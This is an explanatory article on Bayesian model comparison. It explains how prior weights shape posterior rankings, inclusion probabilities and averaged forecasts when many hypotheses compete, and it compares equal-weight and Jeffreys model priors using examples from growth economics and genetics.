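# How Bayesian conclusions depend on the prior when many hypotheses compete

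## How Bayesian reasoning compares many hypotheses

Bayesian model comparison is a statistical method for judging competing explanations of the same data. An explanation definite enough to give the data a probability is a hypothesis, which statisticians usually call a model. The analyst lists the candidate hypotheses, which together form the hypothesis space, and gives each a prior weight, which is its probability before looking at the data. The analyst then revises each probability according to how well the hypothesis accounts for the data, and the result is its posterior weight.

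*A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (Mattei, 2019) traces the Bayesian comparison of hypotheses to papers that Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published between 1919 and 1923, and to Jeffreys's 1939 book *Theory of Probability*. J. B. S. Haldane and Alan Turing independently developed similar ideas, and Turing designed related tests for breaking Enigma codes. *Model Uncertainty* (Clyde and George, 2004) describes how comparisons among very large numbers of hypotheses became routine only once computers were fast enough.

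### Bayes' rule for a list of hypotheses

Write y for the data and M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on for the hypotheses. Bayes' rule gives the posterior weight of any one of them, Mᵢ, as

P(Mᵢ | y) = P(Mᵢ) × p(y | Mᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ P(Mⱼ) × p(y | Mⱼ)

where P(Mᵢ) is the prior weight and p(y | Mᵢ) is the probability that Mᵢ gives the data. The sum at the end runs over the whole hypothesis space and makes the posterior weights add up to one.

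Because of that sum, a hypothesis's posterior weight always depends on which other hypotheses are in the list. Mattei defines the weight as the probability that the hypothesis is true given the data, if one accepts the priors and one of the listed hypotheses is true. The last condition often fails, above all in the social sciences, where nobody expects a short formula to be the real mechanism. Mattei therefore prefers to interpret the weight more loosely, as the probability that a model is the most useful one in the list. On either interpretation, a bad hypothesis can have a weight close to one if the others in the list are worse.

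Dividing the rule for one hypothesis by the rule for another removes the sum:

P(Mᵢ | y) ÷ P(Mⱼ | y) = (P(Mᵢ) ÷ P(Mⱼ)) × (p(y | Mᵢ) ÷ p(y | Mⱼ))

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Suppose an analyst initially considers M₁ three times as probable as M₂, and the data turn out to be twice as probable under M₂. The posterior odds are then 1.5 to 1 in favor of M₁. Other hypotheses affect this comparison only if their presence led the analyst to choose different prior odds for M₁ and M₂.

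Lavine and Schervish argued, as Mattei reports, that the Bayes factor measures only the change in the odds, whereas many statisticians read it as the evidence that the data supply, separate from anyone's starting opinion. If the odds against a hypothesis start at a million to one, a Bayes factor of 100 in its favour still leaves them at ten thousand to one.

### The two places where a prior enters

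Most hypotheses contain unknown quantities, called parameters, and the probability they give the data depends on the values of those parameters. If a coin lands heads in eight of ten tosses, the hypothesis that the coin is fair gives this result a probability of 0.044, because that hypothesis has no unknowns. Under the hypothesis that the coin has some unknown bias, the probability of the result depends on the bias, so the analyst has to average over the possible biases. The average is weighted by a parameter prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities inside one hypothesis. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally probable in advance, the average is 1/11, or 0.091.

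That average is the marginal likelihood. For a hypothesis M with parameters θ it is

p(y | M) = ∫ p(y | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

which weights the probability of the data at each value of θ by the prior probability of that value. This is the quantity that goes into Bayes' rule. In the coin example the Bayes factor is 0.091 divided by 0.044, or about 2 in favour of a biased coin.

Suppose the analyst had considered only biases towards heads and spread the parameter prior evenly from 0.5 to 1. The marginal likelihood of the biased hypothesis rises to 0.176 and the Bayes factor to about 4. The tosses and the prior weights of the two hypotheses are unchanged.

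An analysis therefore contains two kinds of prior. The prior weights of the hypotheses set the prior odds, while the parameter priors within the hypotheses help set the Bayes factor. Clyde and George describe this setup as three successive draws: a model from the prior weights, then parameter values from that model's parameter prior, then data from the model with those values. Reporting Bayes factors instead of posterior weights removes the effect of the prior weights but not that of the parameter priors.

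### Variable selection and two trillion hypotheses

The number of hypotheses grows very quickly when each one is a combination of simple choices. The standard example is variable selection. An economist wants to know why some countries grew faster than others and has a list of k candidate variables, such as initial income, life expectancy, schooling or the rule of law. A regression predicts growth as a weighted sum of some of these variables. Each variable can be included or left out, so there are 2^k possible regressions, and each one is a hypothesis.

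With 41 candidates there are 2^41, or 2,199,023,255,552, possible models. A much-studied problem in growth economics has this many, which explains the title of Steel and Ley's working paper *We Just Averaged over Two Trillion Cross-Country Growth Regressions* (1999). Longer lists of candidates are now common. *On Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection* (Berger, García-Donato and Pericchi, 2026) discusses a genetic study with 4,088 candidate genes, for which the number of models has more than 1,200 digits.

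Nobody can hold a considered opinion about each of two trillion regressions, so analysts assign the prior weights by a general rule. Berger and colleagues note that the routine choice for many years was the equal-weights prior, which gives every model the weight 1/2^k. Using it means making a strong assumption about how many variables matter, even though it looks neutral.

### A case with two variables

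The quantities that analysts report from such a space are easiest to see in a small example. Suppose there are only two candidate variables, schooling and trade, which give four models. The figures in the table below are invented. Only ratios of marginal likelihoods matter, so the table shows each model's marginal likelihood divided by that of the model with no variables. The last column shows each model's growth forecast for one country.

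| Model | Prior weight | Marginal likelihood | Posterior weight | Forecast growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither variable | 0.25 | 1 | 0.01 | 2.0% |
| Schooling only | 0.25 | 42 | 0.42 | 3.0% |
| Trade only | 0.25 | 2 | 0.02 | 2.2% |
| Both variables | 0.25 | 55 | 0.55 | 3.2% |

With equal prior weights, each hypothesis's posterior weight is its marginal likelihood divided by the sum of all the marginal likelihoods, which is 100 here. The highest-probability model is the hypothesis with the largest posterior weight. In this example, it is the one with both variables, which has a weight of 0.55.

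A variable's inclusion probability is the sum of the posterior weights of all models that contain it. For schooling that is 0.42 + 0.55 = 0.97, and for trade it is 0.02 + 0.55 = 0.57. Given the data, schooling almost certainly belongs in the regression, but the data provide little evidence either way about trade. Naming only the winning model hides this difference.

Bayesian model averaging combines the forecasts of all the models, weighting each by the model's posterior probability. The averaged forecast is 0.01 × 2.0 + 0.42 × 3.0 + 0.02 × 2.2 + 0.55 × 3.2, or 3.08%. An analyst who used only the most probable model would forecast 3.2% and would understate the uncertainty, because the other models hold 45% of the posterior probability.

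Working through every model in this way is called enumeration. *Reversible Jump MCMC With No Regrets* (2026) uses it as the gold standard for judging faster, approximate methods. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) describes another space of four models, which arises when researchers pool the results of several studies. The models combine two yes-or-no questions, whether an effect exists and whether its size varies from study to study. The researchers usually want to know whether the effect exists, so they add up the probabilities of the models that include it and of those that don't, much as one does for the models that contain schooling.

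Two trillion models are too many to enumerate, so analysts run a random search that mostly visits models with high posterior weight. Ley and Steel (2006), in *Jointness in Bayesian Variable Selection With Applications to Growth Regression*, ran such a search on the 41-variable problem, with data on 72 countries and equal prior weights. It visited 148,342 models, which by their estimate held about 70% of the total posterior probability. The best model had about 1% of the probability among the visited models, and the top 1,606 together had half. Yet four variables had inclusion probabilities of 0.94 or higher. Fernandez, Ley and Steel (2001), in *Model uncertainty in cross-country growth regressions*, had found the same wide spread of probability in these data and took it as a reason to average over models.

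### Three conclusions from one analysis

An analyst can draw at least three conclusions from the same posterior weights: which hypothesis ranks first, how probable it is that a claim shared by many hypotheses is true, and what will happen in a new case. Changing the prior may affect some of these conclusions more than others.

The toy case shows that the model with the highest marginal likelihood need not have the highest posterior weight. Suppose a more sceptical analyst gives each variable a prior probability of one third, instead of one half, of belonging in the regression. The prior weights become 4/9 for the model with neither variable, 2/9 for each of the models with one, and 1/9 for the model with both, while the marginal likelihoods stay the same. The posterior weights, in the order of the table, are now 0.03, 0.57, 0.03 and 0.37, so the model with schooling alone has overtaken the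 model with both. The Bayes factor favoured the model with both by only 55/42, or about 1.3, so prior odds of two to one for schooling alone were enough to reverse the ranking.

Meanwhile, the inclusion probability of schooling has fallen only from 0.97 to 0.95, and the averaged forecast only from 3.08% to 3.03%. The two leading models both include schooling and make similar forecasts, so moving weight from one to the other changes little.

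That stability depends on the leading models agreeing. They disagree about trade, and its inclusion probability falls below one half, from 0.57 to 0.40. Forecasts can also move. If the model with both variables had forecast growth of 5.0% instead of 3.2%, the averaged forecast would have dropped from 4.07% to 3.70%. Models do disagree on that scale in practice. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (Steel, 2017) cites work by Durlauf and colleagues on whether capital punishment deters murder, in which estimates of net lives saved per execution ranged from −63.6 to 20.9 depending on the model.

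The full growth data show a similar pattern. In *On the Effect of Prior Assumptions in Bayesian Model Averaging*, Ley and Steel (2008) analysed the 41-variable problem under eight priors, combining two parameter priors with four ways of weighting the models. Depending on the prior, the highest-probability model contained from 5 to 20 variables, and its posterior weight ranged from 0.21% to 6.22%. Three variables (income in 1960, the Confucian share of the population and investment in equipment) had inclusion probabilities above 0.75 under all eight priors. The probabilities for others varied widely. The Hindu share of the population, for example, had an inclusion probability of 0.97 under one prior and 0.01 under another.

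To test prediction, they split the countries at random 100 times, each time fitting the models to 85% of them and predicting the rest. The averaged predictions had a mean score between 1.58 and 1.65 under all eight priors, compared with 2.05 for a model with no variables (lower is better). The worst single score varied more, from 2.47 to 2.85. In this problem, the choice of prior strongly affected which model was best and produced opposite extremes in the claims about single variables, but it hardly changed average predictive accuracy.

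The conclusion an analyst needs depends on the purpose. Clyde and George use decision theory to show that choosing the highest-probability model is best if the only reward is for naming the right model and near misses count for nothing. If the penalty is the squared error of a forecast, it is best to report the averaged forecast. Steel argues that economists are usually in the second situation, because they ask about things like the effect of primary education on growth and have no reason to tie the answer to one regression.

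The same goes for claims that many models share. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, recommend inclusion probabilities as the more useful summary when every model has a small posterior probability, which they say is often the case. *Inferences in Bayesian variable selection problems with large model spaces* (2011) extends the idea to other properties of a model, such as the number of variables it contains. In the toy case with equal weights, the probability that exactly one variable belongs in the regression is 0.42 + 0.02 = 0.44.

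Sometimes, though, people want the ranking. A scientist may need to know which of many proposed mechanisms is most probable, and an average over all of them does not show that. When a great many hypotheses compete, the question is therefore how much each of these conclusions, including the ranking, depends on the data, how much it depends on priors that the analyst could reasonably have chosen differently, and how the analyst can tell.

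## Why small posterior weights make rankings fragile

How far a conclusion depends on the prior weights follows directly from Bayes' rule. Let wᵢ be the prior weight of hypothesis i, not yet scaled so that the weights add up to one, Lᵢ its marginal likelihood and pᵢ its posterior weight. Then

pᵢ = wᵢLᵢ ÷ Σⱼ wⱼLⱼ

Scaling all the w's up or down together changes nothing, because the common factor cancels. Only the ratios between them matter.

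### How a posterior weight responds to its prior weight

Suppose the analyst multiplies wᵢ by a factor c and leaves the other weights alone. The numerator grows by the factor c. The denominator grows too, but only through one of its terms, and that term makes up a share pᵢ of the total. The new posterior weight is

pᵢ′ = c pᵢ ÷ (1 + (c − 1) pᵢ)

For small changes this gives a simple elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity for each 1% change in another:

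∂ ln pᵢ ÷ ∂ ln wᵢ = 1 − pᵢ

A hypothesis with 1% of the posterior probability has an elasticity of 0.99, so a 10% increase in its prior weight raises its posterior weight by almost 10%. At 99% the elasticity is 0.01, and the same increase raises the posterior weight by about 0.1%. The table shows the effect of doubling the prior weight.

| Posterior weight before | Elasticity | Posterior weight after doubling | Relative increase | Increase in percentage points |
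|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.98% | 98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 18.2% | 82% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 66.7% | 33% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 94.7% | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.5 |

The best growth regression in Ley and Steel's search had a posterior probability of about 1%, so that probability was almost proportional to the regression's prior weight.

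If the analyst instead measures the change in the scaled prior probability, πᵢ, and shrinks the other probabilities in proportion to make room, the elasticity is (1 − pᵢ) ÷ (1 − πᵢ). With thousands of hypotheses, πᵢ is close to zero, so the two versions nearly agree.

Raising the prior weight of one hypothesis also lowers the posterior weights of all the others. The elasticity of pᵢ with respect to a rival's prior weight wⱼ is −pⱼ, where pⱼ is the rival's posterior weight. Because this elasticity is the same for every other hypothesis, they all lose the same proportion of their weight and keep the same order among themselves. Doubling the prior weight of a rival with a posterior weight of 1% reduces each of the other posterior weights by about 1% of its value, while the reduction is a third if the rival starts at 50%.

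The same formulas hold for a group of hypotheses whose prior weights all change by the same factor, with the group's total posterior weight in place of pᵢ. Analysts rarely change one prior weight at a time. A new rule that favours short regressions over long ones, for example, changes the prior weights of whole families of models together, so the posterior can move much further than one would expect from the small posterior weight of any single model.

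*Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (Giordano, Broderick and Jordan, 2017) gives the general result behind these formulas and traces versions of it back to Diaconis and Freedman in 1986. The rate at which any posterior average changes as the prior changes equals the posterior covariance between the quantity averaged and the change in the logarithm of the prior. Here the quantity is an indicator that equals 1 if hypothesis i is true and 0 otherwise. Its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is the change in pᵢ per unit change in ln wᵢ. Its covariance with the indicator for hypothesis j is −pᵢpⱼ, because the two hypotheses cannot both be true. Dividing each by pᵢ gives the elasticities above.

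The theorem also covers averaged forecasts. If hypothesis i forecasts fᵢ and the average over all hypotheses is f̄, the averaged forecast changes by pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) per unit change in ln wᵢ. One hypothesis can therefore move the averaged forecast only if it has substantial posterior weight and its forecast differs from the average. The covariances are easy to estimate from a random sample of the posterior. The software described in *poscosea* (2026) estimates such covariances to measure how much a conclusion depends on each observation.

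### Relative and absolute sensitivity

The last two columns of the table rank the hypotheses differently. In relative terms the least probable hypothesis is the most sensitive to its prior weight. In absolute terms it is among the least sensitive, since it gains only a tenth of a percentage point. The absolute change is proportional to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is largest when the posterior weight is one half. (For a change as large as doubling, the peak is at about 41%.)

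A claim that a posterior weight is sensitive to the prior is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a scale. The absolute change is usually what matters when deciding whether to act on a hypothesis, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% will seldom alter that decision. But the same rise could move the hypothesis from tenth place to first, so rankings depend on the relative change. Doubling a hypothesis's prior weight doubles its posterior odds against all the rest, whether it started at 1% or 99%, so sensitivity on the odds scale is the same for small and large weights.

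*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) measures changes in the prior and posterior by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of possibilities. The change in the posterior is at most 2/Z times the change in the prior, where Z is the average likelihood under the prior, scaled so that the likelihood never exceeds one. More informative data make Z smaller and the bound looser. The paper concludes that Bayesian inference becomes more sensitive to the prior as data accumulate, which seems to contradict both the elasticity formula and the usual idea that data eventually overwhelm the prior.

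Suppose 1,000 hypotheses have equal prior weight, and the data raise one of them from 0.1% to 99%. If the analyst had halved that hypothesis's prior weight, its posterior weight would have been 98%. If the analyst had instead moved all of its prior weight to another hypothesis, its posterior weight would have been zero. The second change is only 0.001 in total variation, but the ratio of the old prior weight to the new one is infinite. When every prior weight is small, two priors can be close in total variation and still give the same hypothesis weights that differ by an enormous factor, so ratios are usually a more informative measure of disagreement between priors.

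Giordano and colleagues also distinguish sensitivity, a calculated rate of change, from robustness, a judgement. An analyst who knows the rate exactly must still decide how much variation in the prior is reasonable and how much change in the posterior is too much. The rate is also local, meaning that it describes small changes around one prior. Finding the full range of a conclusion over a set of priors is difficult except in special cases.

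### When two hypotheses change places

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the Bayes factor, so a hypothesis that trails another by a posterior ratio r overtakes it if and only if the analyst shifts the prior ratio in its favour by a factor greater than r. In the schooling and trade example r was 1.3, so a twofold shift reversed the order.

Whether two hypotheses change places depends on the ratio of their posterior weights, not on how large the weights are. Two hypotheses at 60% and 40% change places when the prior ratio shifts by a factor of more than 1.5 toward the lower-ranked one, and so do two at 0.3% and 0.2%. A small posterior weight therefore does not by itself make a ranking fragile. Suppose the leader has only 1% and the other 99% is spread evenly over a million rivals, so that each rival has about one ten-thousandth of the leader's weight. The leader's posterior weight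 is still almost proportional to its prior weight, but it stays first unless the prior ratio between it and a rival shifts by a factor of about 10,000.

A large posterior weight, by contrast, guarantees a secure rank. If the leader has 99%, no rival can have more than 1%, so the odds between them would have to change by a factor of at least 99 to reverse the order. If the leader has less than half, a rival may have almost as much, so the security of its rank depends on how far ahead of its nearest rival it is.

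In practice, when the most probable model has a small posterior weight, other models often have nearly the same weight. In *Lecture 8* of a course on model uncertainty, Berger (2012) analysed 178 measurements of ozone with 65 candidate terms, which give 2^65, or about 37 billion billion, possible regressions. After five million steps of a search, the most probable model had a posterior weight of 0.0025. Berger warns that model spaces like this may contain thousands or even millions of models with roughly comparable probability. Six of the terms, however, had inclusion probabilities above 0.95 under both parameter priors tried.

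In a second example, Berger compared four parameter priors using a psychological study of face blindness with 20,083 responses. The model that ranked first under one prior ranked fifth under another. The reversal condition also covers this case, because multiplying Lᵢ by a factor has the same effect as multiplying wᵢ by that factor.

### Why crowding narrows the gaps

A simple model shows how close the leaders are likely to be. Suppose there are N hypotheses with equal prior weights and that their log marginal likelihoods are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. (Logarithms here are natural, so a gap of 1 means a ratio of about 2.7.) As N grows, the best score rises, but the runner-up rises slightly faster, because the tail of a normal distribution falls more and more steeply. The expected gap between the top two is approximately

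σ ÷ √(2 ln N)

*Lossy Compression via Sparse Regression Codes* (2026) proves a more general version. For σ = 1, the k-th largest value is on average smaller than the largest by (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1)) ÷ √(2 ln N), plus an error that vanishes as N grows.

The table below uses σ = 2, so the data are about 7.4 times as probable under a hypothesis one standard deviation above the mean as under a typical one.

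| Number of hypotheses | Expected gap between top two | Prior ratio that closes this gap | Leader's posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 1.7 | about 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.38 | 1.5 | about 0.2% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.31 | 1.4 | about 0.003% |

The order of the top two hypotheses is already fragile when there are a thousand hypotheses, and longer lists make it only a little more so. Going from a thousand hypotheses to a billion divides the leader's weight by more than 3,000, but reduces the prior ratio needed for the runner-up to overtake it only from 1.7 to 1.4.

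The gap also varies between data sets. It roughly follows an exponential distribution, so it is below its average more often than above it. With a thousand hypotheses, doubling the runner-up's prior relative to the leader's would change the winner about 70% of the time. With a million hypotheses, it would do so more than 80% of the time.

As the list of hypotheses grows, the number of serious rivals rises faster than the leader's margin shrinks. In a list of a thousand, roughly twenty hypotheses have posterior weights within a factor of ten of the leader's, compared with about a hundred in a list of a million. Any of these could come first under a prior that favoured it over the others by a factor of ten.

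The model also shows when one hypothesis takes most of the probability. *Order statistics of 1/f^α signals* (Moloney, Ozogány and Rácz, 2011) reports that, for independent normal values, the gap below the k-th largest is 1/k times the gap below the largest. If the first gap is g, the hypothesis in k-th place therefore has a posterior weight of very roughly k^(−g) times the leader's. As the list gets longer, the sum of these weights keeps growing if g is less than 1, so the leader's share shrinks towards zero. If g is greater than 1, the sum levels off and the leader keeps a substantial share.

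Physicists know this threshold from the random energy model, a simplified description of disordered materials. *Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data* (2026) gives the result for a sum of exponentials of normal scores. In the terms used here, the total is spread over a very large number of hypotheses if σ is below √(2 ln N), and the best one dominates if σ is above it. The threshold is 3.7 for a thousand hypotheses and 5.3 for a million, so a standard deviation of 2 is well below both. With σ = 6 and a thousand hypotheses, the expected gap would be about 1.6, and a prior ratio of about 5 would close it. More data usually spread the scores further apart, though how fast depends on the hypotheses.

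### What correlated or heavy-tailed scores change

These figures come from an idealised example. The gap formula keeps only its leading term, which gives 0.54 at N = 1,000, while the exact expected gap is just under 0.6. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (2019), a review, calls the convergence to such limiting results extremely slow. More importantly, real scores are seldom independent or normally distributed.

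All the hypotheses in an analysis are scored on the same data, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, the shared part cancels out of every ratio, and the remainder has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ). With σ = 2 and ρ = 0.75, the standard deviation drops from 2 to 1, so all the gaps halve. For a thousand hypotheses, the prior ratio that closes the expected gap falls from 1.7 to 1.3.

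Correlation may instead be confined to small families of similar hypotheses. The review shows that the maximum then behaves as if there were only about one independent value per family. A million hypotheses in families of 100 would act like 10,000 independent ones. Because the formula depends on the logarithm of N, this widens the expected gap between the best members of different families only from 0.38 to 0.47. But near-duplicates within a family have almost the same score, so the top two hypotheses overall may be much closer.

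The formula no longer holds when correlation extends across the whole list. Moloney and colleagues simulated signals of up to 16,384 values, a million times each, with different strengths of correlation. Weak correlation did not change the pattern of gaps. In a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus a random step, the variation in the maximum grew with the square root of the signal's length, while the gap between the top two values stayed about the same. As the signal got longer, the gap shrank relative to the overall variation much faster than it does for independent values.

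Heavy tails have the opposite effect. They arise here when a few hypotheses account for the data far better than the rest. According to the review, when a distribution's tail falls like e^(−x^δ), the spread of the maximum shrinks as N grows if δ > 1, as for the normal distribution, stays constant if δ = 1 (an exponential tail), and grows if δ < 1. The gap between the top two scores changes in the same way. With exponentially distributed scores and a standard deviation of 2, the expected gap is 2 however many hypotheses there are, and closing it takes a prior ratio of 7.4. A long list therefore does not always have close leaders, so the analyst has to check the scores near the top.

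### The cost of a thin prior in bits

A hypothesis with a prior probability of 1/N has prior odds of 1 to N − 1 against all its rivals combined. To become more probable than all of them together, it needs a Bayes factor greater than N − 1, measured against the average of its rivals. This is about log₂ N bits of evidence, where one bit is a factor of two.

With equal prior weights, the evidence needed to offset a hypothesis's small weight is 10 bits for a list of a thousand hypotheses, 20 for a million and 41 for the two trillion growth regressions, one bit for each candidate variable. Doubling the length of the list adds only one bit. If a hypothesis correctly predicts every toss of a coin that is fair under its rivals, each toss supplies one bit, and 20 tosses are enough for a list of a million. Most evidence is weaker. If the hypothesis is only that the coin lands heads 60% of the time,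 and this is true, each toss supplies about 0.03 bits on average, and 20 bits take nearly 700 tosses.

Berger's *Lecture 4* (2012) illustrates the effect of small prior weights with a search for the Higgs boson in 1,000 energy channels, at most one of which contains a signal. One channel has a reading three standard deviations above zero, and the others contain only noise. Tested alone, with prior odds of one to one, that channel has a 0.96 probability of containing the signal. With a prior weight of 1/1000 for each channel, the probability is 0.019. A reading of 4 would raise it to 0.38 and a reading of 5 to 0.94. These probabilities imply that a reading of 3 supplies between four and five bits of evidence, a reading of 4 about nine and a reading of 5 about fourteen. Raising a prior weight of 1/1000 to even odds takes about ten bits.

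The same calculation explains why the leader's share falls in the normal model. With a thousand hypotheses and σ = 2, the best one typically gives the data about 90 times the average probability, which is 6.5 bits. That is 3.5 bits short of the 10 it needs, so its share is about 9%. With a million hypotheses, the best one needs 10 more bits, but being the best of a larger set adds fewer than five.

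### Unequal weights and close scores

Lowering every hypothesis's prior weight by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. If an analyst extends a list from a thousand hypotheses to a million and every original prior weight falls by a factor of a thousand, the odds between any two of the original hypotheses stay the same. If the new hypotheses also give the data almost no probability, even the posterior weights of the original hypotheses hardly change. The prior affects the order only when it gives hypotheses different weights, and modest differences matter only when the hypotheses fit the data about equally well.

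Prior weights can differ a great deal. In Berger's search for the Higgs boson, a physicist who had decided in advance to put half the prior probability on a signal in that one channel and half on no signal could legitimately have reported 0.96 from the same reading. Commonly used rules also give different weights. Equal weighting gives a five-variable regression the same prior probability as a six-variable one. The Jeffreys model prior gives every model size the same total weight. With 41 candidate variables, there are six times as many six-variable models as five-variable ones, so this prior favours a given five-variable model over a given six-variable one by a factor of 6. That is far more than the factor of 1.4 to 1.7 that separates the leaders in the normal model.

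Unequal prior weights also have more influence when more hypotheses compete. Suppose the log prior weights vary with a standard deviation of 1 and the log marginal likelihoods with a standard deviation of 2, independently and normally. The prior then supplies a fifth of the variance in log posterior weight and, on average, a fifth of the leader's advantage over a typical hypothesis. Among ten hypotheses, the leader's prior weight is typically about twice the median. Among a million, it is nearly nine times the median, because the leader of so many hypotheses usually has both an unusually high prior weight and an unusually high marginal likelihood. This is how Bayesian reasoning should work if the weights reflect real knowledge about which hypotheses are plausible, but if they are a by-product of a convenient rule, part of the leader's advantage comes from that rule.

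## What equal prior weights assume

Giving every regression the same prior weight is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each candidate variable and including the variable if it lands heads, so the rule amounts to a strong assumption about how many variables matter.

### The implied number of variables

An analyst can choose d variables out of k in C(k, d) = k! ÷ (d! (k − d)!) ways. Each of the resulting models has a prior weight of 1/2^k, so together they have

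P(d variables) = C(k, d) ÷ 2^k

This is the binomial distribution, which also gives the probability of d heads in k tosses of a fair coin. Its mean is k/2 and its standard deviation is √k/2. With 41 candidates, the mean is 20.5 variables and the standard deviation is about 3. Models with five variables or fewer have a total prior weight of about 0.0000004. An economist who thinks that growth has a handful of causes, but chooses equal weights, is therefore assigning odds of about 2.5 million to one against that view.

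The assumption gets stronger as the list gets longer, because the standard deviation grows only with the square root of k. Berger and colleagues give the example of searching 1,000,000 genes for those related to a disease. Equal prior weights give the number of active genes a mean of 500,000 and a standard deviation of 500. A binomial distribution this large is almost exactly normal, so about 95% of the prior probability lies within two standard deviations of the mean, on models with 499,000 to 501,000 active genes. Few geneticists would expect half of all genes to affect one disease, or claim to know the number to within a thousand.

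### An unknown inclusion rate

The coin need not be fair. Suppose each variable belongs in the regression with probability q, independently of the others. A particular model with d variables then has prior weight q^d (1 − q)^(k−d), and equal weights are the case q = 1/2. If the analyst does not know q and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally probable, the weight of the model is the average over q:

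P(M) = ∫₀¹ q^d (1 − q)^(k−d) dq = d! (k − d)! ÷ (k + 1)! = 1 ÷ ((k + 1) × C(k, d))

There are C(k, d) models of size d, so each size from 0 to k has a total weight of 1/(k + 1). This is the Jeffreys model prior. Jeffreys started from the sizes instead, giving each an equal share of the weight and dividing that share equally among the models of that size.

The result also follows without calculus. Suppose we draw k + 1 random numbers between 0 and 1, use the first as the inclusion rate, and assign one of the rest to each variable. We include a variable if its number is smaller than the first. When the numbers are sorted, the first one drawn is equally likely to land in any position, so the count of included variables is equally likely to be anything from 0 to k.

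Each variable still has a prior inclusion probability of 1/2, as it does under equal weights, but the inclusions are no longer independent. If the analyst learned for certain that one variable belonged in the regression, the probability for any other would rise from 1/2 to 2/3, because the discovery makes a high inclusion rate more likely. Under equal weights, it would stay at 1/2.

The Jeffreys model prior is one of the beta-binomial priors, which use a beta distribution to describe uncertainty about a proportion, here the inclusion rate. Beta(1, 1) makes all proportions equally likely and gives the Jeffreys prior, while Beta(1, b) with a larger b favours low inclusion rates. According to *A tutorial on Bayesian multi-model linear regression with BAS and JASP*, the statistics program JASP uses Beta(1, 1) by default for its beta-binomial prior.

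### Correcting for the number of candidates

The more variables an analyst tests, the more will look important by chance. Statisticians call this the multiplicity problem. A method corrects for it if it requires stronger evidence for each variable as the number of variables tested grows.

Bayes factors penalize needless variables. A model with an extra parameter spreads its probability over a wider range of possible data, so it assigns less to the observed data unless the parameter improves the fit. But Scott and Berger point out that this penalty does not correct for multiplicity. The Bayes factor between two given models is the same whether the analyst considered ten other variables or ten thousand.

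Suppose each irrelevant variable has a 1% chance of matching the noise well enough to get a Bayes factor above 1 in its favour. If the variables are uncorrelated and the prior weights are equal, the variables that match this well get inclusion probabilities above one half. An analyst who accepts every variable above one half will wrongly accept about one of 100 irrelevant variables and about 100 of 10,000.

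The correction therefore has to come from the prior weights. Under the Jeffreys model prior, the weight of a given model with d variables exceeds that of a given model with one more by a factor of

(k − d) ÷ (d + 1)

Adding the first variable divides the model's prior probability by the number of candidates, whether that is 30 or 60. Later variables reduce it by a smaller factor. With 30 candidates, the tenth variable divides it by only 2.1, because nine good variables already in the regression are evidence that the inclusion rate is not tiny.

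To test the correction, Scott and Berger simulated data that depended on 10 real variables and added 1, 10, 40 and then 90 noise variables to the list of candidates. With 10 noise variables, seven real variables had inclusion probabilities above one half under either prior, as did two noise variables under equal weights and one under the Jeffreys prior. With 90 noise variables, seven real variables were still above one half under equal weights, but so were 10 noise variables. Under the Jeffreys prior, no noise variables were above one half, but only four real ones were. The inclusion probability of a real variable with a coefficient of 0.41 fell from 0.96 to 0.22 as more noise variables were added. Even an analyst who knew the true fraction of real variables would have found only five of them with 90 noise variables, so most of the drop from seven to four comes from searching a longer list.

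Strong signals remain detectable after the correction. In *Multiplicity Control and Model Prior Probabilities*, the lecture that contains the Higgs example, Berger (2012) mixed ten signal readings with up to 5,000 noise readings, again treating the inclusion rate as unknown. A reading of 3.3 standard deviations had a 0.99 probability of being a signal when there were 10 noise readings and 0.16 when there were 5,000. For a reading of 5.8, the probability stayed at 1. At most two noise readings had a probability above 0.6 of being signals, however many noise readings he included.

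On real data the correction can be modest. Scott and Berger applied both the Jeffreys prior and equal weights to ozone data with 65 candidate terms. Of the 17 terms they list, 14 had lower inclusion probabilities under the Jeffreys prior, but only one of those probabilities fell from above one half to below it.

Scott and Berger proved that estimating the inclusion rate from the data and then treating the estimate as known can fail badly. If the model with no variables has the highest marginal likelihood, however slightly, the best estimate of the rate is zero, and the method gives that model a probability of one. The same happens with the full model, which contains every candidate variable, except that the estimated rate is one. In Berger's simulations with 14 candidates, the estimate was zero or one in about 15% of 10,000 data sets.

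### Genes and childhood obesity

The choice between the two priors can determine the result. Berger and colleagues describe an analysis by García-Donato and Steel of the 4,088 candidate genes mentioned earlier. With the Jeffreys model prior, one gene had an inclusion probability of 0.97, and 97% of the genes had probabilities below 0.005. With equal weights, most of the probabilities were close to 0.5 because the data had barely changed the prior. A reader could mistake these probabilities for evidence that about half of the genes matter.

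That comparison favours the Jeffreys prior, but Berger and colleagues found a serious problem with it in a Spanish study of childhood obesity, which had 591 children and 47 candidate variables. The most probable model included all 47 variables, a result they call very surprising and incompatible with prior scientific beliefs.

The cause is the factor (k − d) ÷ (d + 1), which drops below 1 once a model contains more than half of the candidates, so adding another variable then raises the prior weight. The prior gives each model size a total weight of 1/48. Only one model has all 47 variables, so it receives the full 1/48, while the same amount is divided among the roughly 52 billion models with 12 variables. The full model therefore starts with about 52 billion times the weight of any one 12-variable model.

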